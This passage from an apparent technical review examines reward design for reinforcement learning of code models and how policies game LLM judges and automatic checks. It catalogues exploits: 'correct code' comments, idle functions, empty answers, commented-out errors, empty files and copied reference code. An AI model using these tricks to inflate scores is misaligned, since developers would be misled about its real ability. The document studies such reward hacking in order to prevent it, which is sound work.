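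Reward fell as the answers grew longer, so the collapse is better evidence of unstable training than of a policy that had learned to pad its answers for reward. If the policy had been exploiting a preference for long answers, its reward would have risen with their length.

The replacement, CodeScaler, is the same Skywork model after further training on 52,574 pairs of programs, which an earlier policy had written while learning from test results. In each pair, one program passes every test and the other fails at least one. Zhu and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected program solves a different problem, to stop a policy from earning reward with good code for the wrong problem.

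They also changed how the score enters training. A response must contain a single code block, and the code in it must parse. For a problem q and extracted code c, with z as the reward model's raw score, the reward is

The formula leaves high scores almost unchanged. The average raw score for incorrect programs goes from 3.77 to 3.79, and the average for correct programs stays at 10.94. It shrinks the differences between low scores, so raw scores of −5 and −2 end up only 0.12 apart.

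Zhu and colleagues tested the parts separately by training Qwen3-8B-Base on the DeepCoder problems alone. The scores are the percentage of sampled programs that pass each benchmark's tests:

| Reward used in training | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests | MBPP | CodeForces | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.75 | 19.03 | 61.70 | 5.35 | 24.96 |
| General reward model | 18.50 | 23.22 | 67.59 | 8.00 | 29.33 |
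| General reward model with the checks | 20.74 | 27.45 | 69.79 | 10.00 | 32.00 |
| CodeScaler with the checks | 24.80 | 33.94 | 75.90 | 19.61 | 38.56 |
| Test results | 23.60 | 32.00 | 76.01 | 16.43 | 37.01 |

The two checks, strict extraction and the formula, together added 2.7 points to the average, and the better reward model then added 6.6. So the checks account for a little under a third of the improvement over the general reward model. Without the better reward model, the policy would have stayed well below one trained on test results.

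It is less clear how the checks help. They reward answers with one parseable code block, and a benchmark can only run code that its extractor finds, so part of the 2.7 points may come from answers being easier to extract. No experiment ran CodeScaler without the checks, so it is unknown whether a good reward model still needs them. Because this comparison left out the 20,000 synthetic problems, it also doesn't show whether the checks or the better model prevented the collapse.

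The penalty for invalid code took time to work. The share of invalid responses first rose to between 30% and 37%, then fell by step 250 to about 7% for the 8-billion-parameter policy and 1.3% for a 14-billion-parameter one. In a longer run of 650 steps, the reward model's score and the test pass rate rose together. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence against reward hacking. It is evidence against exploits that lower correctness, but a policy could produce the same two curves while adding comments or unused functions to working programs.

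The paper's error analysis gives some reason to check whether the reward model favors longer programs. Among the programs that scored highest in their group, the wrong ones were on average 28% longer than the right ones, and the reasoning that came with them was 38% longer. The reasoning cannot have raised the scores, since the reward model reads only the problem and the extracted code. Harder problems might explain both differences, because they call for longer programs and produce more failures. In one example, a correct solution of 278 characters scored 3.97, while a wrong solution to the same problem, with 661 characters and five lines of comments, scored 7.53. The two also differ in their logic, so the example cannot show how much the comments affected the score.

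### How surface changes move a judge's verdict

Measuring a comment's effect on a program's score requires adding the comment and changing nothing else. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) did this for LLM judges in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*. They took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages, with one correct and one incorrect human solution per problem, and removed all comments. They then made six kinds of change that don't affect a program's behaviour. The judges saw the problem and the code, but no tests or reference solution, and reasoned step by step before giving a verdict.

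The table gives the percentage of wrong Python programs that four of the judges accepted as correct:

| Change to the program | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | 36.5 | 19.3 | 16.5 |
| The comment "correct code" | 49.0 | 48.2 | 34.7 | 41.9 |
| A comment implying an expert author | 39.2 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 16.5 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 44.6 | 48.2 | 31.0 | 18.1 |
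| One function that nothing calls | 32.8 | 43.2 | 19.8 | 17.2 |
| A comment implying a beginner | 29.0 | 32.2 | 13.2 | 15.1 |
| Comments describing a different task | 17.5 | 23.5 | 14.5 | 7.0 |

A two-word comment had the largest upward effect, more than doubling the number of wrong programs that Llama accepted. It also raised Llama's acceptance rate for correct programs from 49.0% to 83.3%. Comments describing the wrong task lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs from 84.7% to 60.5% in Python and by 26.7 percentage points in Java. Larger models were no more resistant to these misleading comments, which affected GPT-4o more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini and the 70-billion-parameter Llama more than the 8-billion-parameter one.

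Moon and colleagues examined two of the changes more closely, using Gemini and Python. Random variable names of a single character made the judge stricter. From two characters upwards they made it more lenient, and the effect grew with length. Idle functions had no consistent effect across judges when there was only one, but several together did:

| Idle functions added | Average length of wrong programs (characters) | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs accepted |
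|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 36.5% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 576 | 43.2% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 615 | 39.7% | 82.8% |
| 4 | 1,020 | 50.3% | 85.0% |
| 6 | 1,501 | 55.1% | 88.2% |
| 8 | 1,975 | 53.4% | 89.3% |

Adding eight idle functions lowered the judge's accuracy, averaged over right and wrong programs, only from 71.6% to 68.0%. Most of the change is not visible in this average, because the judge became more likely to accept programs in general. The experiment cannot separate the effect of length from that of apparent complexity, since every added function increases both.

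Moon and colleagues tried to reduce these shifts by asking Gemini to write test cases before judging. The average shift fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points for wrong programs, but only from 5.2 to 4.2 for correct ones. The comment "correct code" still raised acceptance of wrong programs by 6.7 points. The prompt also lowered accuracy on unaltered programs from 71.6% to 66.8%.

The judge in that test worked through its test cases without running the code, and real execution helps more. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025), a literature review, describes an experiment on Python solutions in which giving a judge a tool for running code raised its agreement with the true verdicts from below 42% to about 72%. But a developer who is already running the code could use the results directly wherever tests exist.

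All the judges in Moon and colleagues' study date from 2024 or early 2025, so the sizes of these effects may differ for newer ones. The judges in the study also had no reference solution to compare with. But even with a reference, a judge can miss even a syntax error, as Fetanat (2026) found with Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*.

Fetanat generated new answers to 421 Python problems from three released models: Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a version trained on test results, and a version trained on the verdicts of a strong judge. The two trained models wrote code that did not parse in 63% and 67% of their answers, mostly because of a surplus closing bracket. The judge accepted 61% of the unparseable answers from the judge-trained model and 83% of its parseable ones. With 128 attempts per problem, the three ways of scoring that model gave very different results:

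| What counts as a success | Base model, pass@128 | Judge-trained model, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts | 97.2% | 96.4% |
| The judge accepts and the code parses | 97.2% | 66.5% |
| The code passes the tests | 44.2% | 28.3% |

The test scores are low partly because many of the prompts leave out the function name that the tests call. In a separate run of the base model with the names supplied, pass@128 on those problems rose from 12% to 79%.

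These broken programs are not a case of reward hacking. When the original study sampled the same two trained models, fewer than 1% of their answers failed to parse, and the model trained on test results shows the same damage as the one trained on the judge. A fault in how the models were released or loaded would fit that pattern, though Fetanat could not establish the cause. Better evidence about the judge comes from a controlled test in which Fetanat added an extra bracket to between 10% and 60% of the base model's answers. The judge's pass@32 changed by at most 0.24 percentage points, so a parse check like CodeScaler's would be useful before an LLM judge too.

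### From a flaw to an exploit

A judge's bias shows that there is an opening, not that a policy will find it. The policy must produce the flawed kind of answer by chance before any reward can reinforce it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a number they call exposure:

exposure = completions per step × share showing the pattern × rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it

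With 256 completions per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of completions and passes 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3. A pattern that appears in only 0.1% of completions and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 0.2, even though it would look like the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone.

Lyu and colleagues used mathematics problems to study 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, learned only from a judge's verdicts, while a hidden rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct. The untrained policy wrote empty answers of these kinds only 19 times in 174,760 responses, and in control runs it did not learn to exploit them within 300 steps. The researchers therefore first fine-tuned the policy to produce each pattern at a chosen low rate.

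The policy then exploited the judge in 12 of 36 main runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, which was also the pattern that the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. No pattern with an exposure below 1.92 became common. Every exploit began on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage. In four further runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and each time the policy exploited another, a simple case of reward bias substitution.

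Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the reward instead. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer showed a chosen trait. The four traits were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a set format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each trait on instruction following and on health questions, and the model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs.

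The policy never exploited the format bonus on health questions, but on instruction following it began to do so around step 300. Exploitation spread slowly, probably because the format was hard to produce. When asked directly for each trait, the untrained model produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95%. The exploit lowered the model's score on an instruction-following benchmark from 31.7 before training to 27.3, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 33.3. Across the six runs, exploitation tended to begin earlier when the trait already correlated with good answers at the start of training.

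Neither study trained a policy to write programs, but their results suggest which exploits to expect in code. Comments and docstrings are common in the output of code models, easy to produce and often found in good programs, so training should quickly reinforce them if a judge overvalues them. A comment that reads "correct code" raises some judges' scores far more, but it may be so rare that training never reinforces it. Developers can estimate the risk before training by counting how often the starting policy writes each pattern.

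### A rise that reference answers did not confirm

The best-documented accidental case comes from question answering rather than code generation. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes sixteen training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o comparing each answer to a reference answer. GPT-4o also graded the model on SimpleQA, a different set that was not used in training. Starting around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from about 5% to about 95% within a few hundred steps.

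Su checked whether the answers contained the reference answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% correct, but only 6.7% matched the reference. The untrained model had matched 8.0%, so the policy had learned nothing about the questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o marked 50.7% correct and 16.0% matched. Su does not explain why the judged score on the SimpleQA sample is so far below the 95% on the training curve, but both scores are far above the match rate.

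Repeating the judging five times changed the scores by about one percentage point, which rules out random error in the verdicts. The layout of the model's answers had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of them had markdown headers, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had an invented section of "key context". The answers were also much longer.

To test whether layout alone could change the judge's scores, Su had GPT-4o add headers and bullet points to existing answers without changing their content, then judged them again. The untrained model's score rose from 5.3% to 17.3% on SimpleQA and from 24.0% to 31.3% on HotpotQA. The exploiting model also gained 10 points on SimpleQA but lost 4 on HotpotQA, as expected if its own layout already scored better with the judge than the new one. When GPT-5 did the rewriting, the exploiting model's score fell on both sets, while the untrained model's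 rose by at least 12 points on each. A weakness of this test is that the rewriting model may know the correct answers and could have corrected some wrong ones. Comparing the rewritten answers with the references would show whether it did.

Su then switched to a five-line prompt for checking only whether the answer means the same as the reference, and saw no further exploitation in many later runs. This is weak evidence for the new prompt, because the old one had failed only once in sixteen runs. At that rate, another sixteen runs with the old prompt would have had a 36% chance of showing no exploitation. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the same grading template as Su in training, warns that a less capable judge may pass very long wrong answers, but reports no experiment on this.

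SimpleQA was a held-out set, but its new questions did not expose the exploit because the grader was the same one used in training. A held-out set of programming problems would fail in the same way if an LLM judge scored it. Executing tests instead would serve the same purpose as Su's reference answers.

### Monitoring during training

Checking the judge thoroughly before training is not always enough. In a large-scale run, the Chinese company MiniMax used rewards from execution for programming tasks. For general tasks such as factual questions and creative writing, it used generative reward models, which are language models that write out a judgement. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company's report on its reasoning model, reports that these reward models preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. MiniMax varied the lengths and sources of the training data, added adversarial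 examples and refined the architecture, but these measures often failed to prevent length bias once reinforcement learning began.

The exposure results suggest that this is partly because a fixed test set contains answers from existing models, while the policy keeps moving towards whatever the reward model overvalues. MiniMax therefore monitored length throughout training. If answers grew without any gain in task success or depth of reasoning, it immediately recalibrated the reward model. It also clipped and normalised rewards to limit the effect of extreme values. The report gives no thresholds, no count of recalibrations and no comparison with a run without them, so it provides stronger evidence for the problem than for the remedies.

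In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) offer a measure that developers could monitor. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, with a judge that marks each rubric criterion as met or not. Every 25 steps, they calculated the "exploitation rate", which is the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that three stronger judges all rejected.

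| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the stronger judges' scores levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The most common grading error, at 33% of cases, was to give credit for a criterion that had two requirements when the answer met only one.

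Calling three strong judges at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no judge. They sampled answers from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the policy's probability of producing those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, the signal correlated with the stronger judges' scores at 0.91 to 0.97, and its best point fell within 100 steps of theirs.

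Training with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not solve the whole problem. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges rating without one preferred the untrained model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the gains were on criteria for whether an answer included something, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that such criteria were associated with longer answers containing more claims. A code rubric that gives points for comments, error handling and an explanation of running time would encourage the same result, even if the judge applied it accurately, unless it also deducted points for clutter and wrong output.

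## Experiments with rewards for format, parsing, compiling and style

Adding the comment "correct code" to a program doesn't change whether it parses or compiles. Rewards based on these checks are repeatable and take little compute, but a useless program can also pass them. Whether training shifts the policy towards useless programs depends on what else earns reward and how often the policy can solve the problems.

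### Why designers pay for partial success

A model learns nothing from a reward for passing every test if none of its programs pass. In *SecureCodeRL*, Sijwali and Saha (2026) found that a DeepSeek model with 6.7 billion parameters wrote valid Python for 83.4% of competition-style prompts but passed all the tests for only 14.3%. For StarCoder2-7B, the figures were 20.2% and 1.3%.

If all problems were equally hard, only about 10% of groups of eight programs would contain a success at StarCoder2's pass rate. In the other 90%, all eight programs would fail, so the tests would provide no training signal for GRPO. A reward for valid syntax would vary within about 84% of the groups.

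Many of the failing programs were also close to working. About 60% printed the wrong output, and about 25% printed nothing, sometimes because they computed a value but never printed it. A pass-or-fail reward gives these programs the same 0 as a syntax error. Sijwali and Saha therefore award 0.2 for code that parses, and raise this to 0.4 if it also runs without an error and to 0.6 if it prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed.

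Each kind of partial credit has a cheap way to earn it:

| The reward pays for | A cheap way to earn it |
|---|---|
| A fenced code block | An empty block, or one word inside it if the check requires some text |
| Code that parses | A single comment, which Python accepts as a complete program |
| A project that compiles again | Commenting out the lines with the error |
| Code that runs | The statement `pass`, which does nothing |
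| Any output | `print(0)` |
| No findings from an analyser | An empty file |
| Names shared with a reference solution | The right names in a program that does not run |

In *SecureCodeRL*, the staged score makes up 60% of the total reward. The other 40% comes from Bandit, a tool that looks for insecure patterns in Python code. The program `print(0)` has a staged score of 0.6 and no insecure patterns, so it earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 of a possible 1, which leaves only 0.24 for solving the problem.

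The experiment is too small to show whether the staged reward helped. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on 20 prompts. The fine-tuned starting model wrote valid code for 9 of them. Two policies trained with PPO wrote valid code for 3 and 5, and a third, which continued training from one of these, did so for 12. Only the third passed any tests, and it did so on one prompt. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot, and they did not run a pass-or-fail reward for comparison.

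### Format rewards at their maximum

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that practitioners often complain online of a format reward of 1.0 alongside an accuracy of exactly zero on mathematics problems. The format reward is for things like putting the final answer in a box, and a policy can learn to do this before it can solve the problems. These reports are anecdotes, but Ouyang and colleagues recorded a similar pattern with code when they trained DiffuCoder, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked text and fills it in over many passes instead of writing from left to right. The format reward soon approached 1, while the test reward stayed near 0 throughout.

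Once every completion earns the full format reward, that reward does no further harm by itself, because it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. If every program also fails, the run has stalled, even though the total reward is higher than at the start.

Verma proposes multiplying the format score by correctness instead of adding it, so that a wrong answer earns nothing for good formatting. This also removes the early help that partial credit was meant to give, because all the answers in a group without a correct one score zero again. The fix therefore works only if the policy already solves some of the problems, and Verma advises starting with tasks where it does.

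### Paying only for a successful compile

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, tested a reward for compilation alone. Their policy, Qwen3-Coder-30B, works as an agent on projects that fail to compile. It reads and edits files, runs the compiler and decides when to stop. They took 1,110 training cases and 400 evaluation cases from an internal build system. No tests were available, so they reduced each developer's repair to the smallest change that fixes the error, and had another model, Kimi-K2.5, judge whether the agent's patch does the same thing as that change.

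In the compile-only run, a patch earned 1 if the project compiled and 0 otherwise. The compile rate rose sharply at first and then fell. The share of patches that both compiled and matched the reference repair stagnated or slightly declined in both training and evaluation. A second run started from the same model with a layered reward of 0 for a patch that failed to compile, 0.5 for one that only compiled and 1 for one that also passed the judge. Correct repairs increased steadily in that run.

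Li and colleagues attribute the result to shortcuts such as commenting out the faulty code, inserting a stub (a placeholder function) or returning early. These shortcuts explain why compiling and correctness diverged, but not why the compile rate fell, since a policy that had learned to comment out errors reliably should have kept producing code that compiled. The share of the agent's edits that applied successfully also fell, which suggests that training was degrading basic skills too. The run is stronger evidence that compilation alone is a poor guide to correctness than that the policy found a reliable exploit.

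The layered reward does not abolish the shortcut. How much it pays depends on the other patches in the group, as the GRPO advantages for three groups of eight show:

| Patches in the group | Shortcut, compile-only reward | Shortcut, layered reward | Real repair, layered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shortcuts, 6 failures | +1.73 | +1.73 | – |
| 1 real repair, 2 shortcuts, 5 failures | +1.29 | +0.71 | +2.12 |
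| 4 real repairs, 2 shortcuts, 2 failures | +0.58 | −0.30 | +0.90 |

When the group contains no real repair, the two rewards have exactly the same effect, and both push the policy towards shortcuts at full strength. Once the group's average reward exceeds 0.5, the layered reward makes shortcuts less likely. This kind of partial credit fades out as the policy improves, except on problems the policy cannot solve.

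Li and colleagues also removed the middle tier after 239 steps of layered training, so that only correct repairs received a reward. Final accuracy was 47.5%, compared with 48.0% with the tier, a difference of two cases in 400. The final compile rate was 84.3%, compared with 86.3%. The policy had already learned from the layered reward before the tier was removed, so this test cannot show how much the middle tier helps at the start of training, when correct repairs are rarest.

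Further training with the layered reward and a separate score for each of the agent's steps raised accuracy to 53.0%. The average number of steps fell from 23.5 to 17.0, so the gain did not come from longer attempts. But a model judges accuracy here, and the policy had trained on such judgments, so some of the gain could come from patches tailored to the judge. The compile-only run avoids this problem because its reward used no judge.

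### Paying only for a clean analysis

The clearest case of a policy that stopped writing programs comes from a reward for code quality. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built detectors that examine code without running it. For security, one detector checks whether user input can reach a database command without first being made safe. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which checks type annotations in Python. The quality reward is 1 if the detector finds no problems and 0 otherwise.

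Yao and colleagues report, without giving figures, that in early runs with this reward alone, the policy learned to produce empty code or comments. The incentive is plain, since a file with no statements has no faults to find. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies, lists such trivial code as one example of how optimising a single automated quality signal invites gaming. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used several reward objectives to train a model to write secure code, so that it would stay useful as well as safe.

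Yao and colleagues responded by adding the share of unit tests passed to the quality score, along with a reward of −1 for code that does not run. An empty file avoids this penalty because it runs without error. With equal weights, it still earns 0.5, as much as a program that passes every test but has one vulnerability. The tests matter because working code with no findings earns a higher reward of 1.

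They tested the combined reward by training Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes. They counted a task as solved only if the program passed both the tests and the detector, so trivial code could not raise the score. On SafeSQL, a set of database tasks, their method beat every alternative they tried at all three sizes. On a broader security benchmark, it did best with the two larger models, but ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better with the smallest.

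The security part of that score is less certain than the functional part, because a similar detector supplied the reward. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) found that analysers flagged only about 5% of the insecure programs on one benchmark, so a clean report can be very weak evidence of security. That study gave models the analysers' findings as guidance, without reinforcement learning. Its two Qwen2.5 models removed the flagged pattern but often broke the program when the repair required restructuring. A reward for having no findings would give those broken programs full credit.

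### Credit and penalties for code that does not run

Some rewards give credit even to programs that fail to run. *DEONTICBENCH* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to translate legal rules and the facts of a case into Prolog, whose programs consist of facts and rules called predicates. Running the program should give the answer, such as the tax owed. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A program that fails to run earns up to 0.2, depending on how many predicates it shares with a reference program.

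The last two rules give a broken program more reward than a working one with the wrong answer. Suppose the generated program and the reference have eight predicates each and share six. They have ten different predicates in total, so the overlap is 0.6 and the credit is 0.12. If the policy's programs are right less than 12% of the time on some type of case, adding a syntax error to all of them would raise the average reward. The trained models stayed below 10% accuracy on the hard tax calculations in the evaluation, but most of the training cases were easier, and on yes-or-no questions even guessing yields an average reward far above 0.12.

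The researchers used Dr. GRPO, which keeps this incentive small because it does not divide by the standard deviation. Suppose one program in a group of five is broken and earns 0.12, while the other four run but are wrong. The broken program's advantage is about +0.10, whereas standard GRPO would give it +2.

The results do not settle whether the overlap credit helped, because Dou and colleagues trained no model without it. Adding reinforcement learning to the fine-tuned model raised its score on yes-or-no tax questions from 26.4 to 51.6 when the prompt contained no examples, but lowered its score on immigration appeals from 48.5 to 40.3. Each of these scores is uncertain by more than 15 points in either direction.

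Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *TORL*, tested a penalty for code that does not run. Their policy solves mathematics problems and can write Python partway through an answer, see the output and continue. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the penalty subtracts 0.5 from any response containing code that fails to run. Adding the penalty when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model did not improve accuracy, and they left it out of their main experiments.

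They suspect that the penalty encourages overly simple code, which rarely crashes but also solves fewer problems. They did not test this, but the arithmetic of GRPO makes it plausible. If every answer in a group is wrong, the penalty is the only difference between their rewards, so the update favours responses that avoided a crash, including those with simple code or no code.

The penalty may also have been unnecessary. In the main experiments, which did not use it, the share of responses containing code rose from 40% to 80% in the first 100 steps, and the share of code that ran without errors also kept rising. Correct responses contained working code more often than wrong ones, so rewarding correct answers already rewarded code that runs. Rewarding passed tests should have the same effect, since a program that crashes fails its tests. CodeScaler's validity rule is better justified because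 CodeScaler runs no tests during training.

### Static checks in diffusion code models

The best evidence in favour of rewards that never run the code comes from Ouyang and colleagues. They trained two diffusion models, DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, with one reward at a time. The static-checking reward is the score from the style analyser Pylint divided by ten, and it applies only to code that parses. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which all three sampled programs passed the tests:

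| Reward used in training | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Parsing | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity to a reference | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

On HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, DiffuCoder scored 13.2 points higher when training rewarded it for static checking results than when it rewarded it for test results. The static-checking reward did not use the HumanEval tests, so the result passes an important check for a genuine gain. Static checking also cut the time for generating and scoring each batch by 9.4%, because it runs no tests.

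The analyser accounts for little of the 13.2-point gap. A reward for producing extractable code, whatever the code does, was enough to reach 65.2, which covers 11.3 of those points. The 53.9 baseline is the score after training on tests that almost no program passed, not the score of the untrained model, so part of the gap may exist because the test reward failed to improve the model or made it worse.

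The all-of-three measure also enlarges differences in reliability. If every task were equally hard, scores of 53.9 and 67.1 would mean that a single program passes 81% and 88% of the time, respectively.

The other columns give less support. DiffuCoder gained 0.6 points on LiveCodeBench, the harder benchmark. Dream-Coder gained 1.8 points on HumanEval and 0.4 on LiveCodeBench, where the simple format reward did twice as well as static checking. The parsing reward halved DiffuCoder's LiveCodeBench score, and the researchers conclude that rewarding code only for being well-formed encourages valid programs that do the wrong thing.

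All runs used a single random seed, and one result suggests that chance plays a large part. DiffuCoder scored 14.9 on LiveCodeBench when trained with the test reward alone and 14.0 with the format reward alone, but 8.9 with their sum. It also scored below 11 with every other mixture that included the test reward. Most mixtures improved Dream-Coder, and the one with all five rewards raised its score from 3.6 to 11.1. Ouyang and colleagues found that the easy rewards in each mixture soon reached their maximum and accounted for most of the rise in total reward, while the test reward hardly changed. Some mixtures also made programs much longer without improving accuracy.

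Pylint's default formula could reward padding, because it divides the number of findings by the number of statements. One minor finding in a program of five statements gives a score of 8 out of 10. Adding five tidy statements that do nothing raises the score to 9. The experiments limited completions to 256 tokens, which left little room for such padding.

### Combining format, correctness and quality

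Robeyns and Aitchison (2025), in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, used an analyser that combines Pylint, MyPy, Bandit and other tools, and weights each finding from 0.5 for a remark to 10 for a critical fault. The quality score is 1/(1 + W), where W is the sum of the weights. Program length does not enter the formula, so adding tidy filler does not raise the score, and unused functions, variables and imports lower it. The scheme should therefore favour short code.

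The total reward is 0.2 for format, 0.3 for the share of tests passed and 0.5 for quality. The format term requires exactly one complete code block. Robeyns and Aitchison trained three small models on 200 synthetic Python problems, with and without the quality term, and measured them on held-out problems:

| Model | Quality without the term | Quality with it | Tests passed without the term | Tests passed with it |
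|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 56.7% | 69.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 30.5% | 21.7% |

To check for reward hacking, the researchers showed annotators pairs of programs, one from each Qwen model, and asked which was of higher quality, without revealing which model had written which. The annotators preferred the program from the model trained with the quality term in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% interval 71.6% to 84.3%). That model's programs were also shorter on average, though the paper gives no figures for this.

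For the Qwen model, this is strong evidence of a real improvement, because the quality gain held when people graded the code instead of software, and correctness rose on held-out problems. The annotators judged only how the code looked, so the evidence for correctness comes from the tests. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not suffer is true only of the two larger models, since OLMo passed fewer tests with the quality term than without it.

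Shorter code went with higher correctness in another experiment. *Option-GRPO* (Kadam, 2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to use unfamiliar software libraries, with rewards from several layers of execution checks. The model reached a pass@1 of 61.4%, compared with 52.7% for ordinary GRPO, and its code was 27% shorter. But the method also restricts which library functions the policy can call next, so the code may be shorter because of that restriction rather than the reward.

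### What separates the successes from the failures

One way to compare these rewards is to calculate what a trivial output would earn under each. In the table, a trivial output is an empty program, a function that returns a constant, or a patch that comments out the faulty code:

| Reward | Trivial output | Working program with one fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyser only (Yao and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | Empty code and comments |
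| Analyser and tests, equal weights (Yao and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.5 | More programs both correct and free of findings |
| Format, tests and analyser (Robeyns and Aitchison) | 0.7 | 0.64 | Correctness up in two models, down in one |
| Compilation only (Li, Su and colleagues) | 1 | 1 | Correct repairs stagnated |
| Compilation and judged repair (Li, Su and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 | Correct repairs increased |

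Both clear failures gave a trivial output the maximum reward, so solving the problem could not earn the policy any more. The more successful rewards all reserved the maximum for programs that also worked, but they still gave a trivial output at least half of it. Under Robeyns and Aitchison's weights, such an output earns more than a correct program with one fault of medium severity. Reserving the maximum for working programs therefore doesn't fully explain why these rewards were more successful.

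Whether a trivial program earns more than a real attempt also depends on the policy's ability. Given the scores of the models trained without the quality term, a well-formatted attempt would earn an average of 0.81 for Llama, 0.75 for Qwen and 0.69 for OLMo, while a trivial program with no findings earns 0.7. OLMo is the only model for which a trivial program would have earned slightly more than a real attempt, and the only one whose correctness fell. Three models are too few to establish the pattern, and Robeyns and Aitchison do not report whether OLMo's programs became trivial.

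*Kevin* (2025), which trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, also found that reward hacking depended on the model's ability. Its early experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model, which often copied the reference implementation instead of writing its own. The researchers explain that when a model cannot produce a correct program, hacked programs are likely to be the only ones with a positive reward, and GRPO's normalisation then reinforces them disproportionately. They switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it still left the hardest operations to the existing library. They closed this exploit with a stricter format check that gave 0 to any answer calling those library functions.

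Designers can also make full success more common instead of rewarding partial success. In some of their runs, Ouyang and colleagues showed the model part of the reference solution during training but not during evaluation. When shown the first half and rewarded for test results, DiffuCoder scored 68.9 on HumanEval, compared with 53.9 without hints and 67.1 with static checking. The method was sensitive to its settings, with scores from 53.3 to 68.9 across nine combinations of hint type and amount. But the best combination matched static checking while rewarding only programs that pass tests.

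## Checks on length, markup and executability in a finished run

After a run ends, its developers can sample completions from the initial and final policies, save both sets, and analyse them repeatedly. The comparison is fair only if both sets answer the same problems with the same prompt, token limit and sampling settings. Verma lists sample size, decoding settings and the extractor as the first things to check when an evaluation result does not reproduce. In one of Verma's evaluations, the ranking from 36 samples changed when the sample grew to 500.

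### Comparing the policies at equal length

Suppose a score rises from 54% to 66% during training while the answers get longer. Sorting the completions into short and long, with the same cut-off for both policies, might give this:

| Completions | Share before | Score before | Share after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Long | 20% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| All | 100% | 54% | 100% | 66% |

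The overall score is the average of the two bands' scores, weighted by their shares. Before training it is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%, and afterwards it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%. Neither band's score improved, so the policy did not get better at answers of a given length, and the whole rise comes from writing more long answers.

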